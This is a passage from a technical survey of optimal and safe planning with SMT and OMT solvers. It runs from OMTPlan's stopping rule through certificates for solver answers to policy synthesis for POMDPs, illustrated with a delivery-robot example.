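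OMTPlan therefore needs only a simple stopping rule. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no plan exists. If the optimal solution reaches the goal without the suffix, it is the best plan of any length. Otherwise, the planner increases n and tries again.

An unfinished search can still limit how far a known plan could fall short of the best. *Optimal Planning as Constraint Optimization* (Giunchiglia and Tacchella, 2022) presents a generalisation of OMTPlan in which the cost found at each horizon is a lower limit on the cost of every valid plan. For the robot, the result at n = 2 shows that no plan earns more than 12. A user who already has the plan worth 11 could stop there, knowing it is within 1 of the best.

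### Rewards that the robot can collect again and again

The optimality proof works only if the suffix never overstates the cost of a real continuation. The suffix records whether an action happens, but not how often. If a plan recharges five times after step n, the suffix includes the cost of only one recharge. This does not invalidate the proof, because it understates the cost of the continuation.

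With rewards, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose the robot can patrol the building up to five times and earns 3 for each patrol. If the designer enters the reward as a negative cost, the suffix counts only 3, although the real plan could earn 15. The solver may then accept a short plan as globally optimal even though a longer one earns more.

Positive action costs also ensure that the search ends if a real plan exists. A solution that uses the suffix must have an action in every concrete step, so its cost rises with n. Eventually every such solution costs more than the best real plan, and the solver returns that plan. If some actions had zero cost, the solver could fill the concrete steps with them and still use the suffix at every horizon.

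Translating rewards into costs worked for the robot because each job is available only once, which limits the total reward to 13. With unlimited patrols, there may be no maximum. If a patrol uses 4 units of charge and earns 3, then a patrol followed by a recharge returns the robot to the same charge with a net reward of 2. The robot can repeat this forever, so although every horizon still has a best plan, a long enough horizon always has a better one, and no global optimum exists. The bound based on the number of states also fails, because removing the steps between two visits to the same state can now lower the total reward. A designer who wants a global optimum has to change the objective, for example by discounting later rewards or maximising the average reward per step.

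### How well OMTPlan performs

Leofante and colleagues compared OMTPlan with two other methods, allowing 30 minutes per problem. OMTPlan did badly on problems where actions add or subtract fixed amounts. It solved 18 of 63 gardening problems, while heuristic search and a translation into mixed-integer programming both solved all 63. These problems need long plans with few simultaneous actions, so the formulas become too large. Even where the best plans are short, solutions that use the suffix can remain optimal for many horizons, which prolongs the search.

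OMTPlan did better with more complicated arithmetic. On problems where the size of a change depends on other variables, it solved 52, against 49 for an almost uninformed search and 23 for the translation. On 36 problems about granting access to secret documents, where the cost of an action depends on the current state, OMTPlan solved 26 and the almost uninformed search solved 16.

### Actions that take time

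In *Expressive Optimal Temporal Planning via Optimization Modulo Theory*, Panjkovic and Micheli (2023) extended the method to actions that take time and overlap. Each concrete step stands for a moment when an action starts or ends. The solver minimises either the total cost or the makespan, the time when the last action finishes. They prove that any plan the procedure returns is optimal, and that it eventually returns one if an optimal plan exists.

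Their proofs rely on two assumptions about time. The first, ε-separation, is that consecutive moments in the plan are at least a fixed amount ε apart. If the gap only had to be greater than zero, there might be no best plan, just as there was no best sale when the depot accepted any amount of electricity less than 4. The second, no self-overlap, is that an action cannot start again while an earlier run is still in progress. A modeller who wants two machines to do the same job at once therefore has to describe two separate actions.

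For minimum makespan, the proof that the search ends gives an explicit horizon of 2N⌈d/m⌉ + 1, where N is the number of actions, d is the shortest possible makespan, m is the shortest duration of any action, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 20 actions, a best plan of 60 minutes and a shortest action of 5 minutes, the horizon is 481. The search often ends much sooner, but with a horizon this large, the general guarantee that it ends is little help in predicting running time.

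They tested their planner on 200 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. OPTIC, the only other publicly available planner that could handle these problems, mainly looks for good plans but can sometimes prove one optimal. The table shows the number of problems for which each planner proved a plan optimal. The new planner's figures are for the best of its four versions.

| Type of problem | Problems | OPTIC | New planner |
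|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial job scheduling | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| Industrial painting | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Mending fuses by matchlight, shortest time | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Mending fuses by matchlight, lowest cost | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| Choosing among optional goals | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 41 | 110 |

OPTIC found a plan for 104 problems, but for 63 of them it did not prove that the plan was the best. The new planner was inefficient on other standard problems that need long sequences of actions.

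A loose suffix is one reason for slow proofs. In an example from *Abstract Action Scheduling for Optimal Temporal Planning via OMT* (Panjkovic and Micheli, 2024), a robot has to fetch a package from the next location. In the suffix, unloading the package at the robot's own location makes it possible to load it there, and loading it makes it possible to unload it, so the package appears at its destination without the robot fetching it. This impossible solution has a makespan of about 8, while the real plan takes about 12, so the solver selects the impossible one and has to keep increasing the horizon. The paper's improved version requires each action in the suffix to come after whatever made it possible, which removes these circular dependencies and gives a better estimate of the time still needed.

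### Problems that no procedure can always solve

Better suffixes cannot remove every failure. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that planning with numerical variables is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Any answer OMTPlan gives is still correct, but without a limit on the horizon it would run forever on some problems.

For actions with durations but no numerical variables, the answer depends on the two assumptions about time. Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2020), in *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time*, proved the following results:

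| Can an action overlap itself? | Minimum gap between conflicting events | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed ε, or anything above zero | PSPACE-complete, like classical planning |
| Yes | Fixed ε | EXPSPACE-complete, which is much harder |
| Yes | Anything above zero | Undecidable |

Ruling out self-overlap therefore makes a complete method possible for problems of this kind. *Deciding Unsolvability in Temporal Planning under Action Non-Self-Overlapping* (Panjkovic, Micheli and Cimatti, 2022) gives procedures that, under this assumption, can prove that no plan exists, whereas most temporal planners may never stop on an unsolvable problem.

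A planner that stops without finding a plan has proved nothing about longer plans. For systems whose quantities change continuously between actions, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that a failed search leaves it unclear whether a solution exists. A user who reads "no plan found" as "impossible" could abandon a task that needs a plan just one step longer than those the planner searched.

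### Safety after the last step

A horizon also limits claims about safety, because a plan can meet every hard constraint up to step k and still end in a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

The original robot avoids this problem because every job is a round trip. Suppose the designer splits the far job into two actions. Going out uses 2 units of charge and earns the reward of 7 on arrival, and coming back uses 3. While the robot is out, waiting uses 1 unit per step, and the robot can recharge or start other jobs only at the depot. At k = 3, the best plan is near, small, out, with charges of 10, 7, 5 and 3. All four states are safe, and the plan earns the full 13. But the robot will then break the limit within two steps whatever it does, because returning would leave a charge of 0 and waiting twice would leave 1.

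The optimiser tends to choose such plans because they collect the reward for going out and end before the return trip lowers the score. A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can wait at the depot without lowering the score and start the same three actions just before the horizon ends.

One repair is to require the plan to end in a safe terminal set, a set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. Writing W(s) for "s belongs to the set", the designer has to establish two facts:

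- Every state in W meets the hard constraints.
- From every state in W, some action leads to another state in W.

Control engineers call a set W controlled invariant if, from every state in W, the robot can take some action that keeps it in W. The planner adds W(sk) to the formula, which requires the state at step k to be in W. The plan keeps the robot safe up to step k, and after that the robot can always take an action that keeps it inside W.

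For this robot, W could contain every state in which the robot is at the depot with a charge of at least 2, since it can wait there indefinitely. The best plan for k = 3 is then near, out, back, with charges of 10, 7, 5 and 2 and a reward of 11.

The choice of W affects how much reward the planner gives up. At k = 2, a plan that must end at the depot earns at most 7. But a robot that is out with at least 5 units is also safe, because it can return with 2. If the designer adds these states to W, the planner can choose the plan near, out, which ends with a charge of 5 and earns 11. Making W too small reduces the reward or leaves no acceptable plan, but the guarantee still holds. Including even one state from which the robot cannot stay safe would make the guarantee false.

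Checking the second fact directly means showing that a suitable action exists for every state in W, which is harder for a solver than finding one plan. The designer can make the check easier by naming the action for each state in advance, which here means waiting at the depot and returning from anywhere else. The solver then looks for a state in W where the named action is impossible or leads out of W. If it finds none, W is safe in the model.

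The other repair is to end the plan in a repeating safe loop. The planner adds the condition that the last state equals one of the earlier states s0 to sk−1. The robot can then repeat the actions between the two visits forever, passing only through states the solver has already checked. For example, if a patrol uses 4 units of charge, patrolling and then recharging takes the charge from 10 to 6 and back to 10. The comparison has to include everything that affects what the robot can do next, such as its charge, its location and the jobs it has finished. It should leave out the reward counter, which may never return to an earlier value.

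The solver finds the loop itself, so the designer does not have to work out a terminal set, but the whole loop must fit within the horizon. If the model has finitely many states, any execution that stays safe forever must eventually repeat a state, so the solver will always find a safe loop if the robot can stay safe forever and the horizon is long enough. With real-valued quantities, a system can stay safe without ever returning to exactly the same state. The designer can sometimes relax the condition and let the robot finish the loop with at least as much charge as it had at the start. This is valid only if extra charge never makes an action impossible or unsafe.

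## Checking the solver's answer

The guarantees described so far assume that the solver makes no mistakes. If the solver returns a plan, a user can check it by following the actions to see where they lead. An answer of "no plan exists" or "no better plan exists" is harder to check because it depends on the solver's entire search.

### Replaying a plan

To check the plan *far, near*, a validator starts the robot with a charge of 10 and confirms that it can do the far job. The validator then subtracts 5, confirms that the robot can do the near job, and subtracts 3. The plan ends with a charge of 2 and a reward of 11. This check needs only a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the solver found the plan.

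The usual tool for checking a plan is VAL, a program that checks a proposed plan against the planning problem. Bit-Monnot and colleagues run it on every plan their factory planner extracts from a solver's witness. Because VAL works from the original problem and not the solver's formula, it can also catch mistakes in the translation between them. VAL could itself contain a bug, but *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) reports that a validator with a machine-checked correctness proof has existed since 2018.

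### Proving that no better plan exists

A claim that a solution is optimal has two parts. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) separates them for the design of small circuits, where the first part is that a circuit with m gates exists and the second is that no circuit with m − 1 gates exists. The circuit itself proves the first part. For the second, Pandey has a SAT solver write out a proof that the formula for m − 1 gates is unsatisfiable, and a separate program checks the proof.

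The same method works for plans. To confirm that 11 is the best reward for the robot at k = 2, the user replays the plan worth 11, adds r2 > 11 to the formula, and asks for a proof that the result is unsatisfiable. The proof could consist of two cases:

1. If the first action is not *far*, it earns at most 4. The second earns at most 7, so r2 is at most 11.
2. If the first action is *far*, the second cannot be, so it earns at most 4. Again r2 is at most 11.

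Together they cover all 22 possible sequences. If the replay and the proof both succeed, the user no longer has to trust the optimiser, and the answer of 11 could even have been a guess.

A proof meant for a computer has smaller steps. Each logical step lists the earlier clauses it depends on, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Arithmetic steps include multipliers. Take the contradiction from the earlier example, between x ≥ 0, y = x + 1 and y < 1. These facts imply:

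- −x ≤ 0
- x − y ≤ −1
- y < 1

Adding the three lines gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. The proof only has to give a multiplier for every line (here, 1 for each), and the checker does the arithmetic. Checking the multipliers is easy even when finding them is hard.

Pandey certified 121 optimality results this way, 111 with a checked proof and 10 with a simple counting argument. The median proof was 1.1 MB, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof was 301 MB and took 440 seconds to check. The checker rejected the proofs from Pandey's usual solver, obtained through a standard Python interface, so he had to switch to another solver.

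### Bugs in SMT solvers

Researchers look for solver bugs by fuzzing, or running a solver on large numbers of automatically generated formulas. The most serious bugs they find are soundness bugs, where the solver wrongly returns "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes OpFuzz, a fuzzer whose developers reported 1,092 bugs in a year of testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The solvers' developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs and 489 occurred in the solvers' default modes. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) found 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature solvers. *Once4All* (2025) reported four soundness bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and six bugs that produced invalid witnesses.

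These counts don't measure how often a solver errs on planning formulas, because fuzzers are designed to generate unusual input, and many of the bugs involve theories that a planner may never use, such as strings. But long use doesn't prove that a solver is correct. Three of the Z3 bugs reported in *Once4All* had been in the solver for more than six years.

Replaying the plan catches an invalid witness. A false "unsatisfiable" is more dangerous because it can lead a user to abandon a feasible task or accept a poor plan as the best. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found errors of this kind in Z3 and three other solvers, as well as soundness defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, which Pandey had used. These defects are a good reason to want checkers that are themselves proved correct, though they don't mean that any of Pandey's 111 proofs is wrong.

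### How far certificates have come

Such checkers exist for SAT, and *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (Ihalainen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) describes the correctness of SAT solvers as largely a solved problem. SMT answers are harder to certify because a certificate also has to justify the arithmetic and any rewriting of the formula before the search. Philipp notes that earlier SMT proof checkers either were unverified and skipped some steps, or covered only part of what solvers do.

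Philipp's system adds certificates to Z3 and checks them with verified programs. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The system certified all 3,726 Z3 answers needed to verify 20 software packages, but these packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result is weak evidence about large planning formulas.

Certificates for optimisation are newer, and much of the work concerns MaxSAT, where all variables are true or false. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports that writing proofs added 14 to 29 per cent to the running time on average, depending on the method. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) also reports that writing proofs added little overhead, but that checking them remained a challenge. A planner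 with real-valued charges or times can still use the two-part check above, which needs only an SMT solver that produces proofs.

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a system that reports a planning problem as unsolvable only if a verified checker accepts a certificate. Users still have to trust the parser, the compiler, and the program that expands the problem's general action descriptions into individual actions.

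### A certificate for plans of any length

A proof that r2 > 11 is impossible covers only two-step plans. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate that no plan of any length costs less than B. The certificate proves an invariant, as in the earlier example of the job that uses 9 units, but the invariant also covers the cost so far and has to rule out only goal states reached at a cost below B.

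The robot shows how this works. In the version with costs, each job and each recharge costs 1, skipping a job costs its reward plus 1, and the best plan costs 4. Let n be the number of jobs the robot has neither done nor skipped. Let m be 1 if those jobs need more charge than the robot can use without falling below 2, and 0 otherwise. The invariant is:

cost so far + n + m ≥ 4, and the charge is at least 2

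- **Start:** the cost is 0, n is 3, and m is 1 because the jobs need 10 units and the robot can use only 8. The total is 4.
- **Doing a job:** the cost rises by 1 and n falls by 1. The charge needed and the charge available fall by the same amount, so m stays the same.
- **Recharging:** the cost rises by 1, and m falls by at most 1.
- **Skipping a job:** the cost rises by at least 3, while n and m together fall by at most 2.
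- **Goal:** n and m are both 0, so the cost must be at least 4.

A checker can confirm each line without considering any complete plan. Since the reward is 16 minus the cost, this proves that no plan of any length earns more than 12. The certificates of Dold and colleagues use true-or-false state variables, so the robot's charge would have to be encoded that way.

They also show how A*, a common search algorithm, can write such a certificate as it runs. Writing the certificate adds only a constant factor to the running time if the proofs for the algorithm's cost estimates do. But Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that some classical planning problems have no short certificates unless NP = PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. Checking a certificate can therefore take as long as the original search.

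### Nonlinear motion

A robot that turns moves according to sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every formula that contains them. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid this problem by allowing a small numerical error δ. If every variable has a bounded range, a δ-complete solver always returns one of two answers:

- **unsat:** the original formula has no solution.
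- **δ-sat:** the formula has a solution if each of its equations may be off by up to δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

Inequalities get the same leeway. If both answers are true, the solver may return either.

These solvers give a weaker guarantee when they return a plan than when they report that none exists. With δ = 0.01, a solver could accept a plan that leaves the robot with a charge of 1.99 instead of 2. The errors can also add up. If each of 20 steps misstates the change in charge by 0.01, the final charge could be 0.2 lower than the predicted value. An engineer looking for faults can accept such errors because, as Gao and colleagues argue, a design that fails after a tiny change is hardly safe. They matter more in planning, because the plan has to work when it is carried out.

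One way to check the plan is to fix its actions and ask the solver whether following them could break a constraint or miss the goal. The user now hopes for "unsat", which is an exact answer. This works only if the plan has some margin, because a plan that only just meets a constraint will produce δ-sat.

A δ-complete solver can have bugs like any other, so proofs of its answers are useful here too. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a δ-complete solver that produces such proofs.

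*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses a related tool, dReach, to test whether a plan is really impossible when a planner fails to find one. In the example, a car has to travel at least 30 units in at most 50 units of time and finish at rest. Accelerating and decelerating change its acceleration by 1. A third action, stopping, ends the trip once the car has covered the distance and its speed is zero, and it counts towards the length of the plan. The planner had found no plan under three extra restrictions, and dReach confirmed each result with δ = 0.01:

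| Restriction | Depth | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decelerating | 10 | unsat | 0.3 |
| | 20 | unsat | 1.3 |
| Fewer than two decelerations | 10 | unsat | 541 |
| | 13 | unsat | 4,011 |
| Fewer than four actions | 10 | unsat | 1.9 |
| | 20 | unsat | 8.2 |

For the second restriction, dReach had not finished after more than 48 hours at depths beyond 13, so the experiment doesn't rule out longer plans, but a person can do so with a short argument. After the car has sped up, one deceleration only brings its acceleration back to zero, and the car needs another to slow down. Reversing first doesn't help either, so no plan of any length exists.

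When dReach returns δ-sat, the thesis proposes dividing δ by ten and running dReach again, repeating this until δ reaches about 10⁻⁶. If the result is still δ-sat at that point, the question remains open.

### A correct proof of the wrong formula

A solver can correctly solve a formula that describes the wrong problem. Suppose a programmer writes the robot's charge conditions with > instead of ≥, so that each trip must leave *more* than 2 units. At k = 2, the formula excludes *far, near*, and the solver returns *far, small*, worth 9. The plan passes its replay, and a checker accepts the proof that no plan satisfying the formula earns more, even though the real optimum is 11.

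The two checks therefore cover different errors, assuming that the validator works from the original problem:

| Error | Does replaying the plan catch it? | Does checking the proof catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solver returns an invalid witness | Yes | No proof to check |
| The solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" | No plan to replay | Yes |
| The formula allows an impossible action | Yes, if the plan uses it | No |
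| The formula excludes a possible action | No | No |

The third error cannot make a "no plan" answer false, for the same reason that OMTPlan's abstract suffix cannot.

The fourth kind of error is harder to detect. To look for such errors, Abdulaziz and Kurz wrote a SAT encoding of classical planning, with a machine-checked proof that it excludes no valid plans and admits no invalid ones. They compared it with an established planner, Madagascar, and found that Madagascar sometimes falsely reported that no plan of a given length existed. The verified encoder was about ten times slower.

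Even a verified translation depends on a correct description of the problem. Pandey built the matrices for one cipher with the wrong structure, and his internal checks could not detect the error because they compared each circuit with those same matrices. He noticed only because his method produced 134 gates where the published figure was 121. Philipp found a similar problem inside an SMT solver, whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one given.

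### What happens between the steps

The planning formula constrains only the states s0 to sk, so a plan can satisfy it and still be unsafe between two of those states. Suppose a vehicle moves from position 0 to position 10 in one step, and there is an obstacle at 5. The designer adds the constraint x ≠ 5 to every state, but the only states are x = 0 and x = 10, and both satisfy the constraint. The solver correctly reports that the plan meets every constraint, and a validator that checks only those two states also accepts the plan, even though the vehicle will hit the obstacle.

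Shorter steps may not help. Two equal steps put the vehicle at 0, 5 and 10, so the collision is detected, but three put it at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10, so it is missed. If the obstacle extends from 4.5 to 5.5, steps of at most 1 unit cannot skip it, but the plan needs ten steps instead of one.

A better solution is to constrain the whole movement. For this obstacle, the designer can require both ends of each step to be on the same side:

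(x < 4.5 ∧ x′ < 4.5) ∨ (x > 5.5 ∧ x′ > 5.5)

This is enough if the vehicle moves directly from x to x′. If it could overshoot and come back within a step, x and x′ could both be safe even though the vehicle touched the obstacle on the way. The designer then needs a limit on how far the vehicle can stray, or a tool such as dReach, whose models include the equations of motion and conditions that must hold throughout the movement.

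## Uncertain outcomes and hidden states

In the planning problems so far, every action had one outcome, so the list of actions determined the whole execution. When an action can have several outcomes, a witness describes only one possible execution, which may be unlikely.

Suppose a robot's route leads through three doors, each of which is open half the time, independently of the others. A modeller might give each door a variable that is true if the door is open. If nothing else in the formula fixes these variables, the solver will set all three to true, because the robot cannot reach the goal otherwise. The resulting plan satisfies the formula and passes a replay with the same values, but the robot will get through all three doors in only 12.5 per cent of its runs (½ × ½ × ½).

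Optimisation adds to the problem because the optimiser selects outcomes as well as actions to maximise the reward. Suppose the delivery robot's far job uses 5 units of charge in light traffic and 6 in heavy traffic. For k = 2, the optimiser still returns *far, near*, worth 11, because it can select light traffic. In heavy traffic, the far job would leave 4 units of charge, and the near job would then reduce it to 1.

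Letting the solver choose the outcome of each action is sometimes useful. An engineer looking for faults needs the solver to pick unlucky outcomes, because a single bad execution reveals a fault. An "unsatisfiable" answer is also stronger, because it means no sequence of k actions reaches the goal even with the most favourable outcomes.

### Plans and policies that work for every outcome

With ∃ for "there exist" and ∀ for "for all", the solver has so far been answering this question:

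∃ actions ∃ outcomes: the plan works

A user who needs a reliable plan wants the answer to a different one:

∃ actions ∀ outcomes: the plan works

Here "works" means that the plan is valid and meets every hard constraint.

The second version is easy to get wrong. A modeller might require that, for all outcomes and states, *if* the states follow the transition model T, *then* the goal holds at the end. But the robot's T includes the charge limits, so in heavy traffic no state can follow from doing the near job after the far job. The "if" part is then false, the whole statement counts as true, and the solver accepts the plan because it fails. To avoid this, the modeller has to move the conditions for each action into the "then" part.

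The ∃∀ question is harder because checking even one candidate plan requires a proof that it works for every combination of outcomes. Twenty outcomes that can each go two ways have more than a million combinations. For true-or-false variables, the ordinary question is NP-complete, while the ∃∀ question is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which is presumed to be harder.

One common approach alternates between two searches. The first finds a candidate plan, and the second looks for an outcome that makes it fail. If the second search finds one, the first must find a plan that also works for that outcome. For the robot, the first candidate is *far, near*, which fails in heavy traffic. The next is *far, small*, which is worth 9 and works in both kinds of traffic.

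A policy can do better than any fixed plan, because it chooses each action from what the robot has observed. After the far job, the robot can read its charge and decide what to do next:

| What the solver looks for, with k = 2 | Best answer | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that works for some outcome | far, near | 11 | breaks the charge limit |
| A plan that works for every outcome | far, small | 9 | 9 |
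| A policy that works for every outcome | far, then near if the charge is 5, or small if it is 4 | 11 | 9 |

For a policy, the order of the quantifiers changes to ∃ first action ∀ first outcome ∃ second action ∀ second outcome, and so on, so the second action can depend on the first outcome. This makes the search harder still, and the policy can be very large. With two possible observations per step, a policy for 20 steps may need over a million branches.

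### When the robot cannot see the state

The policy in the table relies on an accurate charge gauge. Without one, the robot would have to use the fixed plan. Many robots fall between these two cases because their sensors are informative but sometimes wrong.

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It gives the probability of each outcome of an action, and the probability of each observation in the state that results. The robot does not know its state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

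b′(s′) = α · Z(s′,a,o) · Σ T(s,a,s′) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. In this formula, T(s,a,s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′, Z(s′,a,o) is the probability of observing o after reaching s′, and α scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If both kinds of traffic are equally likely and the gauge is right 90 per cent of the time, a reading of 5 means that the charge really is 5 with probability 0.9.

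*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) defines goals and safety in terms of beliefs. In a goal belief, the probability of having reached the goal is above one threshold, and in a safe belief, the probability of being in an unsafe state is below another. A valid policy must lead to a goal belief through safe beliefs, whatever the robot observes. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy meets such thresholds, so the paper sets a maximum horizon.

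Their example is a robot that can pick up a cup with either hand. It must end up holding the cup with a probability above 0.8, and the probability of a collision must stay below 0.2. In the model, the left hand succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the right hand 85 per cent, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a collision. If the robot uses its left hand and its sensor then reports no cup, the belief becomes 0.72 for success and 0.28 for a collision. This violates both thresholds, so the valid choice is the right hand. Rewards cannot produce this result, because with a reward R for success and a penalty P for a collision, the left hand scores 0.9R − 0.1P and the right hand 0.85R − 0.1P, so the left hand scores higher for any positive R.

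Wang and colleagues see this as a better guarantee, but whether it is better depends on what the user wants. An operator who counts finished tasks would prefer the left hand, because it picks up the cup more often at the same risk, yet a single discouraging observation is enough to rule it out. Oddly, the rule would also make any action with a risk of collision invalid if a sensor detected every collision, because the probability of a collision after an alarm would be 1.

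A later paper, *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Newaz and colleagues, 2021), points out that the safety threshold applies to each step, not to the run as a whole. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 4 per cent chance of a brief, unnoticed collision, the robot meets a 5 per cent threshold at every step, but its chance of at least one collision during the run is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent.

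### Bounded policy synthesis

The method of the 2018 paper starts with a lucky witness and tries to extend it into a policy:

1. The planner writes a formula for k steps in which each belief follows from the previous belief, the action and the observation. One belief must be a goal belief, and all earlier ones must be safe.
2. The SMT solver returns a candidate plan with one action and one observation for each step.
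3. Starting from the last step, the planner goes through the observations missing from the candidate. For each one, it calculates the resulting belief and runs the whole procedure again from there, within the steps that remain.
4. If every observation has a continuation, the branches together form a valid policy. If one does not, the planner blocks all plans that begin in the same way, up to and including the action before that observation, and the solver looks for another candidate.
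5. When there are no candidates left, the planner removes these blocks, increases k by one and starts again.

The delivery robot example shows why the planner must remove its blocks on plans when the horizon grows. Suppose the gauge is accurate, traffic is as before, and the goal is to finish both the far and near jobs. At k = 2, the solver proposes *far* then *near*, with a reading of 5 in between. If the reading is 4, the robot cannot finish in the one remaining step, so the planner blocks every plan that starts with the far job. Doing the near job first also fails, because heavy traffic on the far job would then leave the robot with a charge of 1.

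At k = 3, the solver can again propose doing the far job first. If the gauge reads 5, the robot does the near job and then waits. If it reads 4, the robot recharges to 8 and then does the near job, which leaves 5. The policy works in both kinds of traffic.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a model of a kitchen with 24 cells, where a robot had to fetch a cup without hitting obstacles whose positions it did not know. The robot could move or look in four directions and pick up the cup with either hand, with a horizon of 20 steps. They estimated that there were at least 10²¹ possible plans, but in the largest test the solver checked only about 120, because the formula restricts the search to beliefs on the way to the goal.

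The time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, because the policy has to cover every observation. In the 2021 tests, which used a kitchen with 36 regions and a horizon of 30, the original method handled up to four obstacles within 1,800 seconds.

The method in the 2021 paper saves time by planning for only some of the possible observations. If the robot makes an observation that the plan doesn't cover, it has to replan. The plan can fail only after such an observation, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of having to replan, which the user limits. With a limit of 0.1, the new method was about five times faster on the problem with four obstacles. With a limit of 0.9, it handled a problem with seven obstacles and more than 100 million states, but that limit guarantees only a 10 per cent chance of success. The actual chance may be much higher, because replanning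 often works.

The planner also checks that every observation it leaves out would lead to a safe belief. If one of those observations occurs and replanning fails, the robot is still within the safety threshold at that step, but it may have no safe action left. Ruling that out would require a safe terminal set or something similar.

### Adding a reward to a valid policy

There may be many valid policies, and the 2018 method returns the first one it finds. *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs With Boolean and Quantitative Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2019) presents a planner that improves the expected reward of such a policy. For each belief the policy visits, the planner looks for a better action, but considers only continuations that meet both thresholds. If an action leads to a belief for which the planner has not yet found a valid continuation, it calls the 2018 method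 to look for one. Every intermediate result is a valid policy, so the user can stop the search early, much as with an OMT search.

The final policy need not be the best. Wang and colleagues prove that its expected reward falls short of the best valid policy's by at most

h · (r_max − r_min) · d + δ

Here h is the maximum horizon, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step. The distance d measures how far a belief relevant to the task can be from the nearest belief the policy visits. The last term, δ, compares the policy with one that ignores the thresholds, and it may never shrink to zero.

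This bound can be too loose to be useful. If rewards differ by up to 10 per step over 20 steps, the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 200. The first term is then 200d, and d can be as large as 2, so the bound is informative only when d is well below 1.

In one test, a robot had to find and tag a moving target in a grid of 29 locations. SARSOP, a solver that only maximises reward, produced a policy with an expected reward of −6.02, but the robot was never more than 53.9 per cent sure of being able to tag the target. The new method guaranteed that the robot would become at least 60 per cent sure.

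The paper also reports a trial in which a real Fetch robot had to pick up a can in an office while avoiding floor signs and filing cabinets. Two marked regions carried a penalty of 10. In the executions shown, the 2018 policy took the robot through both regions and the new policy avoided them.

In one of ten runs, the robot failed to detect a wet-floor sign and ended up in an unsafe state. Wang and colleagues write that the probability of this was still below the threshold, but ten runs are too few to confirm it. One failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The model's error rates were estimates from 100 detections and 100 movements, and the guarantee holds only if those estimates are right.

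### One policy for several environments

A designer may not know which of several models describes the robot's surroundings. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, look for a single policy that is good enough in all of them:

∃ policy ∀ environments: expected reward ≥ ν

where ν is a threshold set by the user. The designer can also restrict the form of the policy, for example to a small decision tree that a person can read.

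Their method, SMPMC, divides the work as an ordinary SMT solver does, but replaces the arithmetic solver with a probabilistic model checker, which calculates probabilities and expected rewards. In their example, a beetle has to reach a corner of a small grid, and a fountain in the middle sprays it in a random direction. The beetle must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Suppose the SAT solver has chosen north for yellow tiles, south for red and west for blue, but has not yet decided on green. The model checker calculates the highest expected reward still possible. If even that is below ν, no completion of the policy can succeed. Because the beetle never reaches a red tile under these choices, the solver then rules out every policy that combines north for yellow with west for blue.

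The highest reward may be an overestimate, because the model checker can let tiles of the same undecided colour take different directions. As with OMTPlan's abstract suffix, an overestimate can delay a rejection but cannot make it wrong.

SMPMC handles several environments by alternating between two searches, as in the traffic example. One candidate policy brought the beetle to the target from its original starting point but failed from another corner. The solver ruled out that policy, and the next candidate worked from all three possible starting points.

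Heck and colleagues ran SMPMC on 372 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Type of problem | Problems | Solved by SMPMC | Solved by the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree for all environments | 112 | 77 | 24 |
| Small decision tree or limited cost, one environment | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Policy for all environments | 82 | 43 | 43 |
| Policy for one environment | 106 | 88 | 86 |

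The large advantage is in the first row, where no existing tool was available and the comparison was with a single large SMT formula that the researchers wrote themselves. In the third row, SMPMC and the competing tool each solved 16 problems that the other did not, so a user might want to run both.

In one of these problems, a robot must collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are, and it slips to the left 10 per cent of the time. SMPMC found a five-node decision tree that uses the slips to move the robot in a spiral until it has visited every cell. This policy collects the rocks wherever they are, but a robot that knew their positions could go straight to them.

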